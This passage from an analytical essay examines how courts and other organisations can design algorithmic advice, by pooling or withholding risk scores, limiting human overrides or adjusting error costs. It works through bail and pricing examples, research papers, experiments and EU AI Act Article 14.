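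Everything the software showed her was true, and someone with the principal's costs would have made the same decisions with or without it. But it moves the risk for some defendants into the disagreement interval, where her bias matters. Without the software, the final risk was always well below or well above both thresholds.

Xu suggests that misaligned preferences may explain why accurate tools have often failed to improve medical and judicial decisions, and even calls such failures expected. The proposition only weakly supports this, because it proves that harmful combinations exist, not that they are common. Errors in combining evidence, like those of the radiologists who treated the AI's predictions as independent of their own, could also explain the failures.

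### Staying silent about the middle

McLaughlin and Spiess consider a third, neutral message that recommends nothing. They point to an existing algorithm for predicting sepsis that can return "I don't know". In their model, a third message gives the decision maker more information than two messages could. If nobody blames her for a mistake after "neutral", she also faces no deviation cost in those cases.

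In the toy case, a decision maker with the principal's costs and no deviation cost should get "release" when the machine's number is below 1/3, "detain" when it is above 2/3, and "neutral" in between, because three equal ranges narrow down the number as much as three messages can. With costs of 1 and 4, the average loss falls from 0.20 with two messages to 0.133 with three.

Now suppose the judge also bears the deviation cost of 5 for a miss after a recommendation to detain. The width of each message's range should then be inversely proportional to the harm she does within it, which gives cutoffs of 0.34 and 0.68. Both rise because the court gives "detain" less often and divides the freed cases equally between the other two messages. The loss is 0.136, compared with 0.206 for the best pair of messages. The third message therefore helps the principal slightly more than it would with a judge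 who has no deviation cost. McLaughlin and Spiess prove more generally in Proposition 9 that the upper cutoff rises with this deviation cost, but only when that cost is small and under the same conditions as their single-threshold result. The proposition doesn't cover the lower cutoff.

By their Proposition 8, if the neutral message carries no deviation cost, the court can always find a policy that does at least as well as both the person alone and the machine alone. It can match the person by sending "neutral" every time, or match the machine by recommending whatever the machine would have done. Someone with the principal's basic costs and a fear of deviating overrules the machine only when the principal would too, so her overrides can't make things worse. The court can then pick the better of the two policies.

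The second half of this argument fails for a judge with fixed costs of 1 and 9, because she overrules the machine when the principal would not. At a sensitivity of 0.5, she does worse than the machine's 320 whether she sees the recommendation or the score.

### Withholding scores

If the software shows a score, the judge may read it as a recommendation, and the court can avoid that only by hiding some scores. McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate this with an example in which wrongly detaining a defendant and wrongly releasing one cost the principal the same, so anyone who shares the principal's costs detains when the risk is above 50 per cent. The risk is the average of the machine's score and the judge's own, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The judge bears an extra cost for a wrongful release whenever the machine's score is above 50 per cent.

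Suppose this extra cost is 0.5, half the ordinary cost of a miss. The best symmetrical policy is then to withhold scores between about 43 and 57 per cent, which removes about a quarter of the harm from the deviation cost. Hiding a narrow band around 50 per cent loses little information, because the judge who assumes 50 per cent is never far wrong. This loss grows with the cube of the band's width, while the benefit grows only in proportion to the width, so a narrow band always helps but a wide enough one does harm.

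The guarantee for withheld scores, in McLaughlin and Spiess's Proposition 10, is more conditional. The judge treats a missing score as the average of the scores the court withholds. If the court withheld every score, she would act as if she had seen the average risk for all defendants. Her decisions would then be the same as without the machine only if a score at that average doesn't push her towards either action. In a court where the average risk is 8 per cent and the principal's threshold is 20 per cent, it might well push her towards release. For the result to match the machine alone, a score at the principal's threshold must also not push her towards either action.

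### A theorem that seems to say the opposite

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, reach a conclusion that looks incompatible with these guarantees. They consider people and machines that each give a probability, and assume that all of them are *calibrated*, so that when a party says 90 per cent, the event happens in 90 per cent of those cases. They show that a fixed rule for turning these probabilities into a yes or a no can guarantee at least the accuracy of the least accurate party only if it practically always follows the same party.

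Sensible rules can fail. Suppose a judge and some software assess 120 defendants, and only the number of mistakes matters, so anyone whose risk is above 50 per cent should be detained.

| Defendants | Judge's estimate | Software's estimate | Bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 90% | 90 |
| 10 | 90% | 20% | 0 |
| 10 | 20% | 90% | 0 |
| 10 | 20% | 20% | 4 |

Suppose the person and the machine assess the same 120 defendants, and both are calibrated. Each gives 100 of them a 90 per cent chance of a bad outcome, and 90 of those 100 have one. Each gives the other 20 a 20 per cent chance, and 4 of those 20 have one. Either would make 14 mistakes alone. Following whichever is more confident leads to 24, because the more confident one is wrong every time they disagree. Averaging the two estimates also leads to 24, because the average for the defendants they disagree about is 55 per cent,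 which still predicts a bad outcome.

Anyone who had seen the table would release a defendant whenever the two disagreed, and would make only 4 mistakes. The theorem and the guarantees differ in whether the rule can be chosen with this kind of knowledge. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the court and the judge both know how the judge's information, the machine's information and the outcome are related, and they let the court choose a policy that fits those relationships. Peng and colleagues require one rule to work however these are related. They name independent predictions and learned knowledge of the relationships as the two conditions that allow other methods to succeed, and Proposition 8 needs only the knowledge.

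The theorem has one exception, for a party that is completely certain. Such a party must be right because it is calibrated, so a fixed rule can safely let it correct the other. Being 95 per cent confident isn't enough, because the 5 per cent of errors might all occur in cases where the two disagree.

A real court is somewhere between these assumptions. It could learn from past cases how its judges' estimates relate to the software's, but it doesn't observe outcomes for the defendants they detained. Without that knowledge, it has no general reason to expect a judge and a machine together to do better than the better of the two.

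### Experiments with loans and facts

*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) tested whether people decide better when they see less of an AI's prediction. In the experiment, 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors approved or rejected simplified versions of real loan applications, earning $0.10 for each correct decision. Some saw no AI prediction, some saw the AI's score, and the rest learned only whether the score was above a cutoff of 30, 50 or 70 per cent.

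The 50 per cent cutoff worked best. Participants who saw it were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the full score and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. They also decided about 7 per cent faster than those with the full score. The other two cutoffs did worse, so simplicity alone can't explain the result. Given the choice, more than half of participants preferred a yes-or-no signal or no AI at all to the full score, and those who chose the yes-or-no signal were willing to give up over a third of their bonus per case for it.

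Dreyfuss and Hoong explain the result by pooling. If a specialist would wrongly reject a loan that scores 55, grouping it with loans that score 80 and 90 can persuade her to approve it. The logic is the same as in the bail example, except that the disagreement here comes from mistaken beliefs instead of different costs.

They also show that when the designer doesn't know what information people have, the best cutoff is approximately the one the AI would use if it decided alone. The accuracy of this approximation depends partly on whether the people who follow the message resemble everyone else. It can be poor. In McLaughlin and Spiess's toy case, the AI alone would use 0.20, but the best cutoff is 0.50.

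The experiment was a favourable test for hiding information, because the specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked. They were like the judge with a sensitivity of zero, for whom hiding the score does no harm. The AI alone would have done better than any of the groups.

The results differ when people can add to what the machine knows. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked online participants to judge whether statements were true. Participants could search the web, and their assessments overlapped only slightly with the AI's. Those who had to make the final decision did best when they saw the AI's exact probability. They did about as well with a three-level "stoplight" version, and significantly worse when shown nothing from the AI.

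Agarwal and colleagues predicted this from a test. Let $V(x)$ be the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing that it has a probability $x$ of being true. If the AI pools statements at 60 and 80 per cent, people see 70 per cent for both, and their accuracy is $V(0.7)$ instead of the average of $V(0.6)$ and $V(0.8)$. Pooling therefore helps only where the curve of $V$ bulges upwards, and the first round of the experiment showed that it bulged downwards. In a second round, they tested five policies, and each result was within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction based on the curve.

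The same test explains why pooling works on the judge without private information. As the score passes 0.10, she switches from release to detention, and the principal's expected loss jumps from 0.40 to 0.90. A court can avoid the jump by grouping scores on both sides of it. (The test assumes that people respond to a group's average risk and to nothing else about the message.)

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference from the loan experiment mainly to what the participants knew. The format may also have mattered, since the loan specialists got an easy yes or no, while the fact-checkers always saw a probability, even when it was the average for a group.

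Both experiments paid participants for accuracy, which was also the designers' goal. They therefore test whether hiding information helps when people have mistaken beliefs. The case for hiding information when people's error costs differ from the principal's still rests on theory.

The principal also has reason to hide detail when the person can investigate a case before deciding. *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) models a person who receives advice, can pay for a closer review, and shares the losses from mistakes with the software's provider. The best advice in this model is coarse, because what matters is whether it prompts a review. It may even group cases on opposite sides of the cutoff for acting immediately.

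### Objections to hiding information

The most obvious objection is that a judge should be able to see the score the court's own software computes. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as Xu quotes it, requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk systems, and a judge who sees only "release" has less information for checking whether the software made a mistake. Publishing the rule for pooling scores answers the objection that pooling is deceptive, and a pooled score, unlike a shaded one, still works after the court explains it. But the judge may still have a duty to consider all the evidence, which would seem to include a score the court has.

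A defendant with a low score would want the judge to know it. In the first example, if every lawyer with a client below 0.05 revealed the score, the remaining defendants recommended for release would have an average risk of 0.125, and the judge would detain them. Lawyers with clients between 0.05 and 0.10 would then have to reveal those scores too, and the judge would detain everyone above 0.10, as if the court had disclosed every score. Pooling therefore requires the court to keep the score from the defence as well as from the judge, which is much harder to justify.

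More disclosure does not always help a person oversee the machine. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) describes an experiment in which 752 people had private knowledge that was crucial for deciding whether to accept the AI's advice. Showing them the AI's reasoning, at length or in brief, made them trust the AI more, agree with it more, and use their own knowledge less.

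Another objection is that the court rarely knows a judge's error costs or biases well enough to decide what to show her. In the example with evenly spread scores, if the court sets the cutoff at 0.20 and the judge's threshold turns out to be 0.09, she detains everyone. The extra loss is 0.10 per case, about three times the extra loss if she had seen the scores. A cutoff of 0.16 would have been safer, because she would follow it at any threshold down to 0.08, and the extra loss would be only 0.004. Xu's weakened flag has the same problem, since a judge slightly more cautious than expected would go back to detaining everyone with a flag.

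One response is to estimate each person's behaviour from past decisions. Using a statistical model, Dreyfuss and Hoong predict that choosing a cutoff for each loan specialist would move about 45 per cent of them away from the common cutoff and raise accuracy by another 2.5 percentage points. A later registration, *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2025), describes a second experiment with signals adapted to individual underwriters. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having a system learn what to reveal from records of how people responded, without a specific model of their biases. These records need to cover each kind of message the system might send, and one of the paper's three tests relied on simulated human responses.

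People may also draw conclusions from silence. Suppose the court shows all scores except those between 0.10 and 0.20, where it disagrees with the judge. She will realize that a missing score means a risk of about 0.15 and detain the defendant anyway. To change her decision, the court must also withhold lower scores, even though showing them would have led her to the right decision. McLaughlin and Spiess allow for such inferences in their model, and note that it might be unrealistic to assume silence carries no deviation cost if it signals an especially high or low risk.

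Withholding scores can also backfire if the judge draws no conclusion from their absence. If the court withheld every score below 0.20 without telling her, she might assume the average risk for all defendants, which is 0.50, and detain the people the court wanted her to release. The court would do better to tell her the average risk for the defendants whose scores it withholds. Telling people that the machine has left a decision to them can also work. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bondi and others in which people performed better when they learned that an AI had deferred to them but did not see its prediction.

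Xu also suggests that people might stop trusting an algorithm altogether if they discover that it strategically withholds information, and proposes experiments to test this. The models don't include this effect because a Bayesian judge already knows the rule for withholding information.

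## When should the principal limit or remove the power to overrule?

A judge still makes the decision, however carefully a court chooses what to show her. The court can go further and decide some cases itself, using only the software's output. It then avoids her bias but loses anything she would have learned about the defendant in the courtroom.

Under the condition in Xu's Proposition 1, letting the judge decide is strictly better if favourable evidence would bring the final risk below 0.10 and unfavourable evidence above 0.20. Otherwise, the principal does at least as well by deciding itself.

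The proof uses the fact that evidence has value only if it changes what the judge does. If she would take the same action whatever she learned, the principal could order that action in advance and incur the same loss. The remaining case is that she releases a defendant after favourable evidence and detains him after unfavourable evidence. If the principal would make the same two choices, leaving the decision to her produces a lower loss than any order given in advance, because an order has to treat both situations alike. But if the unfavourable evidence raises the risk only to 0.15, the principal would release the defendant in both situations, so her detentions can only add to its loss.

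### How a better-informed judge can do more harm

The following example applies the proposition to the bail case, with numbers that are not Xu's. The software estimates a defendant's risk at 9 per cent. On that estimate alone, both the principal and the judge with costs of 1 and 9 would release him, and the principal's expected loss would be 4 × 0.09, or 0.36. In the courtroom, the judge gets a private signal that is equally reliable for good and bad outcomes. The table shows what happens if she decides.

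| How often her signal is right | Risk after favourable evidence | Risk after unfavourable evidence | Principal's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 9% | 9% | 0.36 |
| 60% | 6% | 13% | 0.51 |
| 70% | 4% | 19% | 0.38 |
| 80% | 2% | 28% | 0.25 |

When her signal is right 60 per cent of the time, the defendants she detains have a 13 per cent risk of a bad outcome, which is above her threshold but below the principal's. Out of 1,000 defendants, she detains 364 who would have done well and releases 36 who have a bad outcome. When her signal is right 80 per cent of the time, those numbers fall to 182 and 18. The defendants she detains then have a 28 per cent risk and those she releases have a 2 per cent risk, so the principal would make the same decisions.

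Xu's Proposition 3 describes how making a barely informed agent moderately informed can strictly increase the principal's loss. In the example, the judge ignores her signal until it is right about 53 per cent of the time. At that point she starts to detain people, and the loss jumps from 0.36 to 0.60. The loss doesn't fall back to 0.36 until her signal is right about 72 per cent of the time. Between those two accuracy levels, the principal would be better off with an uninformed judge.

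The jump is abrupt because the signal has only two values. If the judge's impressions follow the bell curves from the earlier examples, the loss rises smoothly to about 0.48 at a sensitivity of 0.3, then falls to 0.37 at 1 and 0.19 at 2.

Better information is harmful only when both parties would choose the principal's preferred action without it. If the software put the risk at 15 per cent, the judge would detain everyone by default, so evidence could only give her a reason to release. Xu's Proposition 4 states that a better-informed agent never makes the principal worse off if the principal can keep the decision when that is better.

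Greater misalignment, by contrast, never helps the principal. If two agents have the same information and one's disagreement interval contains the other's, the principal's loss is at least as high with the agent who has the larger interval (Proposition 6). The agents act differently only at probabilities inside the larger interval but outside the smaller one, and there the principal prefers the less misaligned agent's decision. With the 60 per cent signal, a judge with a threshold of 0.15 releases everyone, and the loss is 0.36. A threshold of 0.10 raises the loss to 0.51, and a threshold of 0.05 raises it to 0.91 because she then detains everyone.

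The proposition can't rank people with opposite biases. Someone with the social worker's threshold of 0.40 has a disagreement interval twice as long as the judge's. He would still be the better choice with the 60 per cent signal, because he would release everyone, as the principal would. With the 80 per cent signal, he would release people even at a risk of 28 per cent, so the judge would be the better choice.

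### Taking away only one kind of override

The same condition determines which scores the court should leave to the judge. In odds, the two thresholds differ by a factor of 2.25. A signal that is right 60 per cent of the time multiplies or divides the odds by 1.5, so the two possible final odds differ by exactly the same factor, which is just too little for them to lie on opposite sides of the disagreement interval. The court should therefore never let a judge with a signal this weak decide, whatever the score.

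If her signal is right 80 per cent of the time, she should decide when the software puts the risk between about 6 and 31 per cent. Taking away the other cases changes decisions only between about 3 and 6 per cent. There, she would detain people after unfavourable evidence, but the court wouldn't, because their risk is still below 20 per cent. Above 31 per cent, she would detain everyone anyway, as the court would on the software's score alone. Below about 3 per cent, both would release everyone.

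So the useful limit on an overcautious judge stops her from detaining people with low scores, as in Kentucky's rule on releasing low-risk defendants. The social worker who finds investigations burdensome needs the opposite limit. If his evidence is also right 80 per cent of the time, he would wrongly leave some families alone when the software puts the risk between 50 and 73 per cent. Allegheny County's automatic investigation of reports with high scores would cover these cases.

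A limit on the wrong side achieves nothing at best, and at worst it stops someone with very good information from acting on it. If the judge's evidence were right 95 per cent of the time, favourable evidence could lower a defendant's risk from 60 per cent to 7 per cent, and she would release him, as the principal would want. A rule that detained everyone with a score above 50 per cent would prevent that release.

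### Authority as a reason to read the file

Xu treats the judge's information as fixed. But a judge who knows the software will decide has little reason to read the file. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, show that this loss of effort can justify leaving the decision to a person even if the machine's choices would suit the principal better.

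In their model, a person and a machine each try to find out which of several projects is good. The machine succeeds with a fixed probability, and the person can improve her chances by working harder. If she succeeds, she favours the project she likes best, which may be worth less to the principal than the principal's own favourite. Whichever has authority acts on its own finding if it has one and otherwise accepts the other's. If neither succeeds, no project is chosen and everyone gets zero.

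Suppose the principal's favourite project is worth 1 to the principal and 0.4 to the person, while hers is worth 0.9 to the principal and 0.8 to her. The machine succeeds half the time. Her effort costs her $e^2/2$, where $e$ is her probability of success. If the machine has authority, her work matters only when the machine fails, so she chooses an $e$ of 0.4. If she has authority, her work pays off whenever she succeeds, and she chooses 0.6. The principal's expected payoffs are

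$$\text{machine in charge: } 0.5 + 0.5\times0.4\times0.9 = 0.68,$$

$$\text{person in charge: } 0.6\times0.9 + 0.4\times0.5 = 0.74.$$

If she had put in the same effort of 0.4 either way, the principal would have got only 0.66 with her in charge. It gives her authority because she works harder when she has it. If her favourite project were worth less than 0.75 to the principal, her extra work would no longer make up for her bias, and the machine should have authority. (For effort costs like these, Athey and colleagues print a formula by which the machine should always have authority. The formula seems to have the ratio of the two effort levels upside down, so the numbers here come directly from their payoffs.)

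A better machine can also make the principal worse off, because it gives the agent less reason to work. With no machine, the agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time and the principal would get 0.72. If the principal adds a machine that succeeds 20 per cent of the time, the agent works less and succeeds only 72 per cent of the time, and the principal's payoff falls to 0.704. Athey and colleagues conclude that a principal may choose a less reliable machine.

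The principal may even choose a biased machine. Suppose the machine that succeeds half the time now recommends a project that is worth 0.8 to the principal but almost nothing to the agent. She works nearly as hard as she would without a machine, to avoid having to accept that project, and the principal's payoff rises from 0.74 to almost 0.80. Athey and colleagues call this "antagonistic AI". A court seems unlikely to choose software because its judges would dislike the recommendations, and a real judge might ignore them. But the example shows that a machine's accuracy alone is a poor guide to its value to the principal.

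Some evidence suggests that people put in less effort when an AI's prediction is more confident. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, participants spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when it gave it an even chance. But this had little effect on the quality of the information they gathered. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which the effect was stronger, and people made better decisions with a less precise AI as a result.

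The timing of the advice also matters. In the model of Athey and colleagues, the person chooses how hard to work before she hears the machine's advice. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study someone who hears the advice first and then decides what else to find out. They measure the quality of her final decision and leave out the effort she put into it. If there are only two possibilities, such as whether or not a defendant would return to court, advice never makes decisions worse on average, because it always makes up for what she no longer learns when she investigates less.

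This guarantee fails with three states. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a patient may have a severe illness that treatment helps a lot, a mild one that it helps a little, or a condition that makes the treatment harmful. Without advice, the doctor orders tests. Advice can make her confident enough to skip them, even though they would have improved her decisions more than the advice does. As the advice becomes more informative, her decisions can therefore get worse before they get better. Chen and colleagues also assume that the doctor's only conflict with the organisation is over the cost of effort, so the guarantee is reassuring for bail only if the judge weighs errors as the court does.

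### Blocking the worst overrides

An organisation can let people propose overrides and block the ones that look worst, instead of fixing in advance which cases a person may decide. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, tested this at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer where three of the four researchers worked. Software there sets discounts of up to 70 per cent, and managers can override it to set larger ones. Their overrides accounted for about 7 per cent of daily prices and 15 per cent of revenue.

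The managers know about fashion trends that the software can't easily detect. But they propose the same discount for a product in every country, while the software can set a different one for each. They also told the researchers that they sometimes distrusted the software.

For the first experiment, the researchers ranked overrides by the predicted difference in profit margin between the manager's price and the software's. They took the half predicted to do worst, covering about 33,000 products in 12 countries, and blocked a random selection of them for 15 days without telling the managers. Prices rose by 30 per cent and revenue fell by 60 per cent, but profit rose by 237 per cent. (The percentage is so large partly because there was little profit to begin with. Without the block, one half of these overrides would have made a loss overall.)

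The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked overrides regardless of their predicted quality. For the products that managers wanted to reprice, this reduced revenue by 38 per cent but had no significant effect on profit. Blocking the better half of the overrides, as predicted by the software, reduced profit. Blocking the other half seemed to increase profit, as in the first experiment, but this time the increase wasn't statistically significant.

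The results support a selective filter over blocking every override or none, although neither experiment compared the three policies directly. Both experiments also measured results over periods of only about two weeks. If a blocked discount leaves coats unsold, Zalando may have to sell them more cheaply later, and the experiments would have missed that loss. Managers who knew about the filter might also learn which overrides get through it.

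It is unclear whether different error costs contributed to the bad overrides. Huelden and colleagues mainly blame overconfidence and the use of one discount for all countries. A filter can work without identifying the cause, as long as it predicts which overrides will do badly. That is easier for a shop than for a court. Zalando can compare earnings at the manager's price and the software's by using each on similar products, but a court can't observe what the people it detained would have done if released.

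A filter would also help a court less than it helped Zalando. The software estimates that detaining someone with a risk of $p$ costs the principal $1-5p$. Blocking the detentions with the highest predicted cost is therefore the same as ordering release for everyone below some risk score. Discounts come in many sizes, so a manager's proposed discount gives a filter more information than a judge's yes or no.

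### A shorter list of options

A principal can also let the person choose but remove some of the options. If there are only two options, removing one decides the case. Real judges have more than two, so limiting them to a few can be better than giving them full discretion or none.

In an invented example, suppose a court can also release a defendant under supervision, which costs 0.2 and halves the chance of a bad outcome. The software puts the risk at 5 per cent, and the judge's private signal is right 80 per cent of the time. If her signal is favourable, the risk falls to about 1 per cent and she releases the defendant. If it is unfavourable, the risk rises to 17 per cent, and the principal would choose supervision, but the judge with costs of 1 and 9 prefers detention.

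| Rule for defendants with a 5 per cent score | Principal's loss per case |
|---|---|
| Judge chooses freely | 0.23 |
| Automatic release | 0.20 |
| Judge chooses between release and supervision | 0.17 |

If she cannot order detention, she does what the principal would do after either kind of evidence. Automatic release also prevents the needless detentions, but it doesn't use what she knows.

*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) studies menus for a different purpose. An algorithm picks a few items from a long list, and a person who doesn't always recognise what is best for her chooses among them. In the paper's example, a map service offers Alice two of three routes. The first is best for her, but when she is shown the first and second, she mistakes the second for the best 10 per cent of the time. An algorithm that shared her preferences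 would show her those two. One that wrongly ranked the third route above the second would show her the first and third, and she would always choose correctly.

An algorithm can thus help someone by having different preferences, as long as the best option stays on the menu and the other options are easy to rule out. But Song and colleagues measure success by Alice's own standards, so their theorems and simulations don't show how a principal should choose a menu for someone whose standards differ from its own. They do show that one menu can't easily suit everyone. In some cases, only an algorithm that varies its menus at random can make every type of user better off than if they chose alone.

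### Choosing from measured responses

All these rules require the principal to know something about the person's thresholds or information. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this requirement in the fact-checking study by comparing people's accuracy at each score with the AI's own. The AI should decide at the scores where it is more accurate.

In the first round, 1,501 participants rated 30 statements each. When the AI gave a statement a 50 per cent chance of being true, participants were right 62 per cent of the time, so their judgement clearly added something. When the AI's probability was below 33 or above 69 per cent, they would have done better to follow it. They overestimated how much they knew, since 29 per cent of the statements they rated as definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues used these responses to calculate how accurate other arrangements would be.

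| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without AI | 67.3% |
| AI | 73.3% |
| People, after seeing the AI's probability | 73.5% |
| AI when it is confident, otherwise people without its help | 74.8% |
| AI when it is confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 75.1% |

The third figure is a measurement and the others are predictions, but a second experiment confirmed the main comparisons. Letting people decide the uncertain cases was significantly better than leaving everything to the AI. Showing them the AI's probability in those cases made no detectable difference.

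The earlier radiology experiment, which found that doctors counted the same evidence twice, led to a similar recommendation. According to its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few should go to a radiologist with AI assistance unless radiologists' mistakes can be corrected.

These people did worse than the AI because they misjudged their own evidence, but Agarwal and colleagues note that the method also works when the decision maker and the designer want different things. A court could measure the principal's average loss at each score when judges decide and compare it with the loss from the best automatic decision. At a score of 9 per cent, it would find a loss of 0.51 for the judge with the weak signal, against 0.36 for automatic release. It could then take the decision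 away from her without knowing whether her costs or her beliefs caused the higher loss. But it would again need the missing outcomes of detained defendants, and it would have to assume that judges respond to a score in the same way after the rule changes.

As the AI improves, people should decide a smaller share of cases. Agarwal and colleagues ran their experiment in 2024 with GPT-4o and later estimated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With the newer model, the best policy would still have people decide a substantial share of the statements, though a much smaller share than with GPT-4o. That policy would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

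### What the law requires

European Union law limits how far an organisation can restrict the power to overrule. Article 14 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. In proportion to the risk, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, and watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation, or stop the system.

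The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in law enforcement, employment and credit assessment. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, reports that the new date for systems built into products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028.

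Xu interprets Article 14 as requiring the principal to always let the person decide, and argues that such a rule can make decisions worse. Xu proves (Proposition 9) that there is some machine signal after which letting the person decide is strictly worse than acting on the signal directly, unless the two thresholds are equal or a private signal can settle the matter completely. The score of 9 per cent with a 60 per cent signal is an example.

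Like Xu's result about withholding software, this one proves only that harmful cases exist. How much they matter depends on how common they are and how much the judge knows. The next table gives the principal's average loss per case if the software's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Who decides | Judge's signal right 60% of the time | Judge's signal right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
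| Software, in every case | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Judge, in every case | 0.416 | 0.325 |
| Whichever is better at each score | 0.400 | 0.324 |

Requiring the poorly informed judge to decide every case raises the loss by 4 per cent. Requiring the better-informed judge to do so barely raises it, while excluding her would raise it by nearly a quarter. With these numbers, a law that always keeps the judge is a precaution that adds fairly little to the loss.

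Xu's reading of Article 14 is also stricter than its wording. The article requires that someone be able to override the system. It doesn't require a person to make every decision, or the person with this power to be the one who handles the case. A county could arguably investigate every high-scoring report automatically, as long as a supervisor could cancel an investigation. A rule that barred everyone from overruling the system would be much harder to reconcile with the article.

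The model also leaves out some reasons for oversight. It assumes that the machine's probabilities are correct, which was not true during Allegheny County's database glitch. Suppose a similar fault gives a score of 9 per cent to some defendants whose true risk is 60 per cent, and that the judge always notices. Releasing one of these defendants costs the principal 2.4 on average and detaining him costs 0.4, so each error she catches saves 2. With the 60 per cent signal, her bias costs about 0.15 in every ordinary case. Letting her decide would therefore be worthwhile if more than about 7 per cent of the scores of 9 per cent were wrong in this way. A narrower rule could keep most of this benefit at less cost by letting her send a case back for rescoring when she finds a data error, but not overrule a score based on correct data.

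Removing the power to overrule can also make decisions less accountable. If a judge detains a defendant, he can ask for her reasons and appeal if they are bad. If a score decided his case, he may be able to find out only how the software works in general. Having a judge sign whatever the software recommends doesn't solve this problem, and an official who has to answer for decisions she had no power to change is in an even worse position. A court that lets software decide cases instead of judges therefore has to name someone who will explain those decisions and can reverse them.

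## Can the principal change the person's error costs instead?

A court could change a judge's error costs instead of taking decisions away from her. With the right costs, she could see every score, decide every case, and still choose as the principal would. Xu's model excludes this option, but employers, insurers and legislatures change people's error costs through bonuses, liability rules and paperwork.

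### Three ways to move the threshold

The judge in the bail example has costs of 1 for a false alarm and 9 for a miss, so her threshold is 0.10. Any one of the following changes would raise it to the principal's 0.20. (These calculations extend the bail example and come from none of the papers on the subject.)

- A charge of 1.25 for each false alarm raises its cost to 2.25, and 2.25/(2.25 + 9) = 0.20.
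- An indemnity, under which someone else bears 5 of the 9 that a miss costs her, gives 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20.
- A flat charge of 1 for every detention, right or wrong, makes her indifferent when $(1-p) + 1 = 9p$, which is at $p = 0.20$.

The flat charge raises the cost of a needless detention from 1 to 2 and reduces her gain from a justified one from 9 to 8. All three changes therefore give her costs in the ratio of 1 to 4, but the costs differ in size. The ratio determines her threshold, while the size determines how much she gains from deciding well, and so how willing she is to read the file. The table shows that gain for 1,000 defendants, with the original machine and private information with a sensitivity of 1.

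| Change | Her effective costs | What reading the file saves her | What the court must observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 9 | 81 | – |
| Charge for false alarms | 2.25 and 9 | 50 | False alarms |
| Flat charge for detention | 2 and 8 | 44 | Only her decisions |
| Indemnity for misses | 1 and 4 | 22 | Misses |

The indemnity weakens her reason to take care more than either charge does. If reading the files took her effort equivalent to a loss of 30, she would read them under either charge but not under the indemnity, and the principal's loss would be 320 instead of 298. That is a bad result if her effort doesn't count. But if it counts as much as the principal's losses, the files aren't worth reading, because reading them saves the principal only 22.

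An indemnity also covers only some kinds of cost. An insurer can pay for a lawsuit but can't undo bad publicity or relieve guilt. If insurance could cover only 3 of the judge's 9 units of cost, her threshold would rise to 1/7, or about 0.14.

A principal cannot charge people for false alarms in bail or hiring, where false alarms stay hidden. Charging is more practical where the safe action shows whether the alarm was false. A hospital sees when a test comes back negative, and a county sees when an investigation finds nothing, so either could charge for a false alarm.

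The court can set a flat charge without data on outcomes, but it has to know the bias it is correcting. The right charge is $p^*(k_F + k_M) - k_F$, which depends on both of the judge's error costs. Under the same charge, a colleague who already shares the principal's costs would end up with a threshold of 0.40. The loss from the colleague's decisions would rise from 298 to 347, more than the 330 from the cautious judge without a charge.

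The flat charge also penalises justified detentions. With her threshold at 0.20, the judge detains about 312 of the 1,000 defendants and pays for every one, although 163 of them would have had a bad outcome. The court could return the money as a fixed addition to her salary without affecting her decisions. But a judge who was assigned riskier defendants would still pay more than her colleagues, and fining judges for detaining people would be very hard to reconcile with judicial independence. Charging the court's budget for each detention might be more acceptable, though a judge may care much less about the budget than about her own money.

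### Charging only for overrides

The court could charge her only when she detains someone against a recommendation to release. This is the flat cost of overriding that McLaughlin and Spiess consider, which can differ between the two recommendations. With the judge's own costs, the thresholds are

$$p_{\text{risky}} = \frac{k_F + d_{\text{risky}}}{k_F + k_M}, \qquad p_{\text{safe}} = \frac{k_F - d_{\text{safe}}}{k_F + k_M},$$

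with neither threshold going below 0 or above 1. A $d_{\text{risky}}$ of 1 raises her threshold to 0.20 after a recommendation to release and leaves it at 0.10 after a recommendation to detain. The principal's loss falls from 330 to 304, most of the way to the 298 that a flat charge on all detentions would achieve. She now pays for about 26 detentions per 1,000 defendants instead of 312.

Charging her 1 for every override, in either direction, would be cruder. It would lower her threshold after a recommendation to detain to zero, and any higher charge would make her follow that recommendation even when she knew it was wrong. The charge would have to exceed 9 to have the same effect after a recommendation to release. McLaughlin and Spiess find such behaviour less realistic as a response to blame or loss aversion, but say it fits a designer who charges for every deviation regardless of the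 result.

With a sensitivity of 1, the two-way charge still reduces the loss, to 309, because she rarely has good reason to release someone the machine would detain. With a sensitivity of 2, the two-way charge raises the loss from 199 to 250, while charging her only when she detains someone the machine would release lowers it to 187.

### Protection for people who follow the machine

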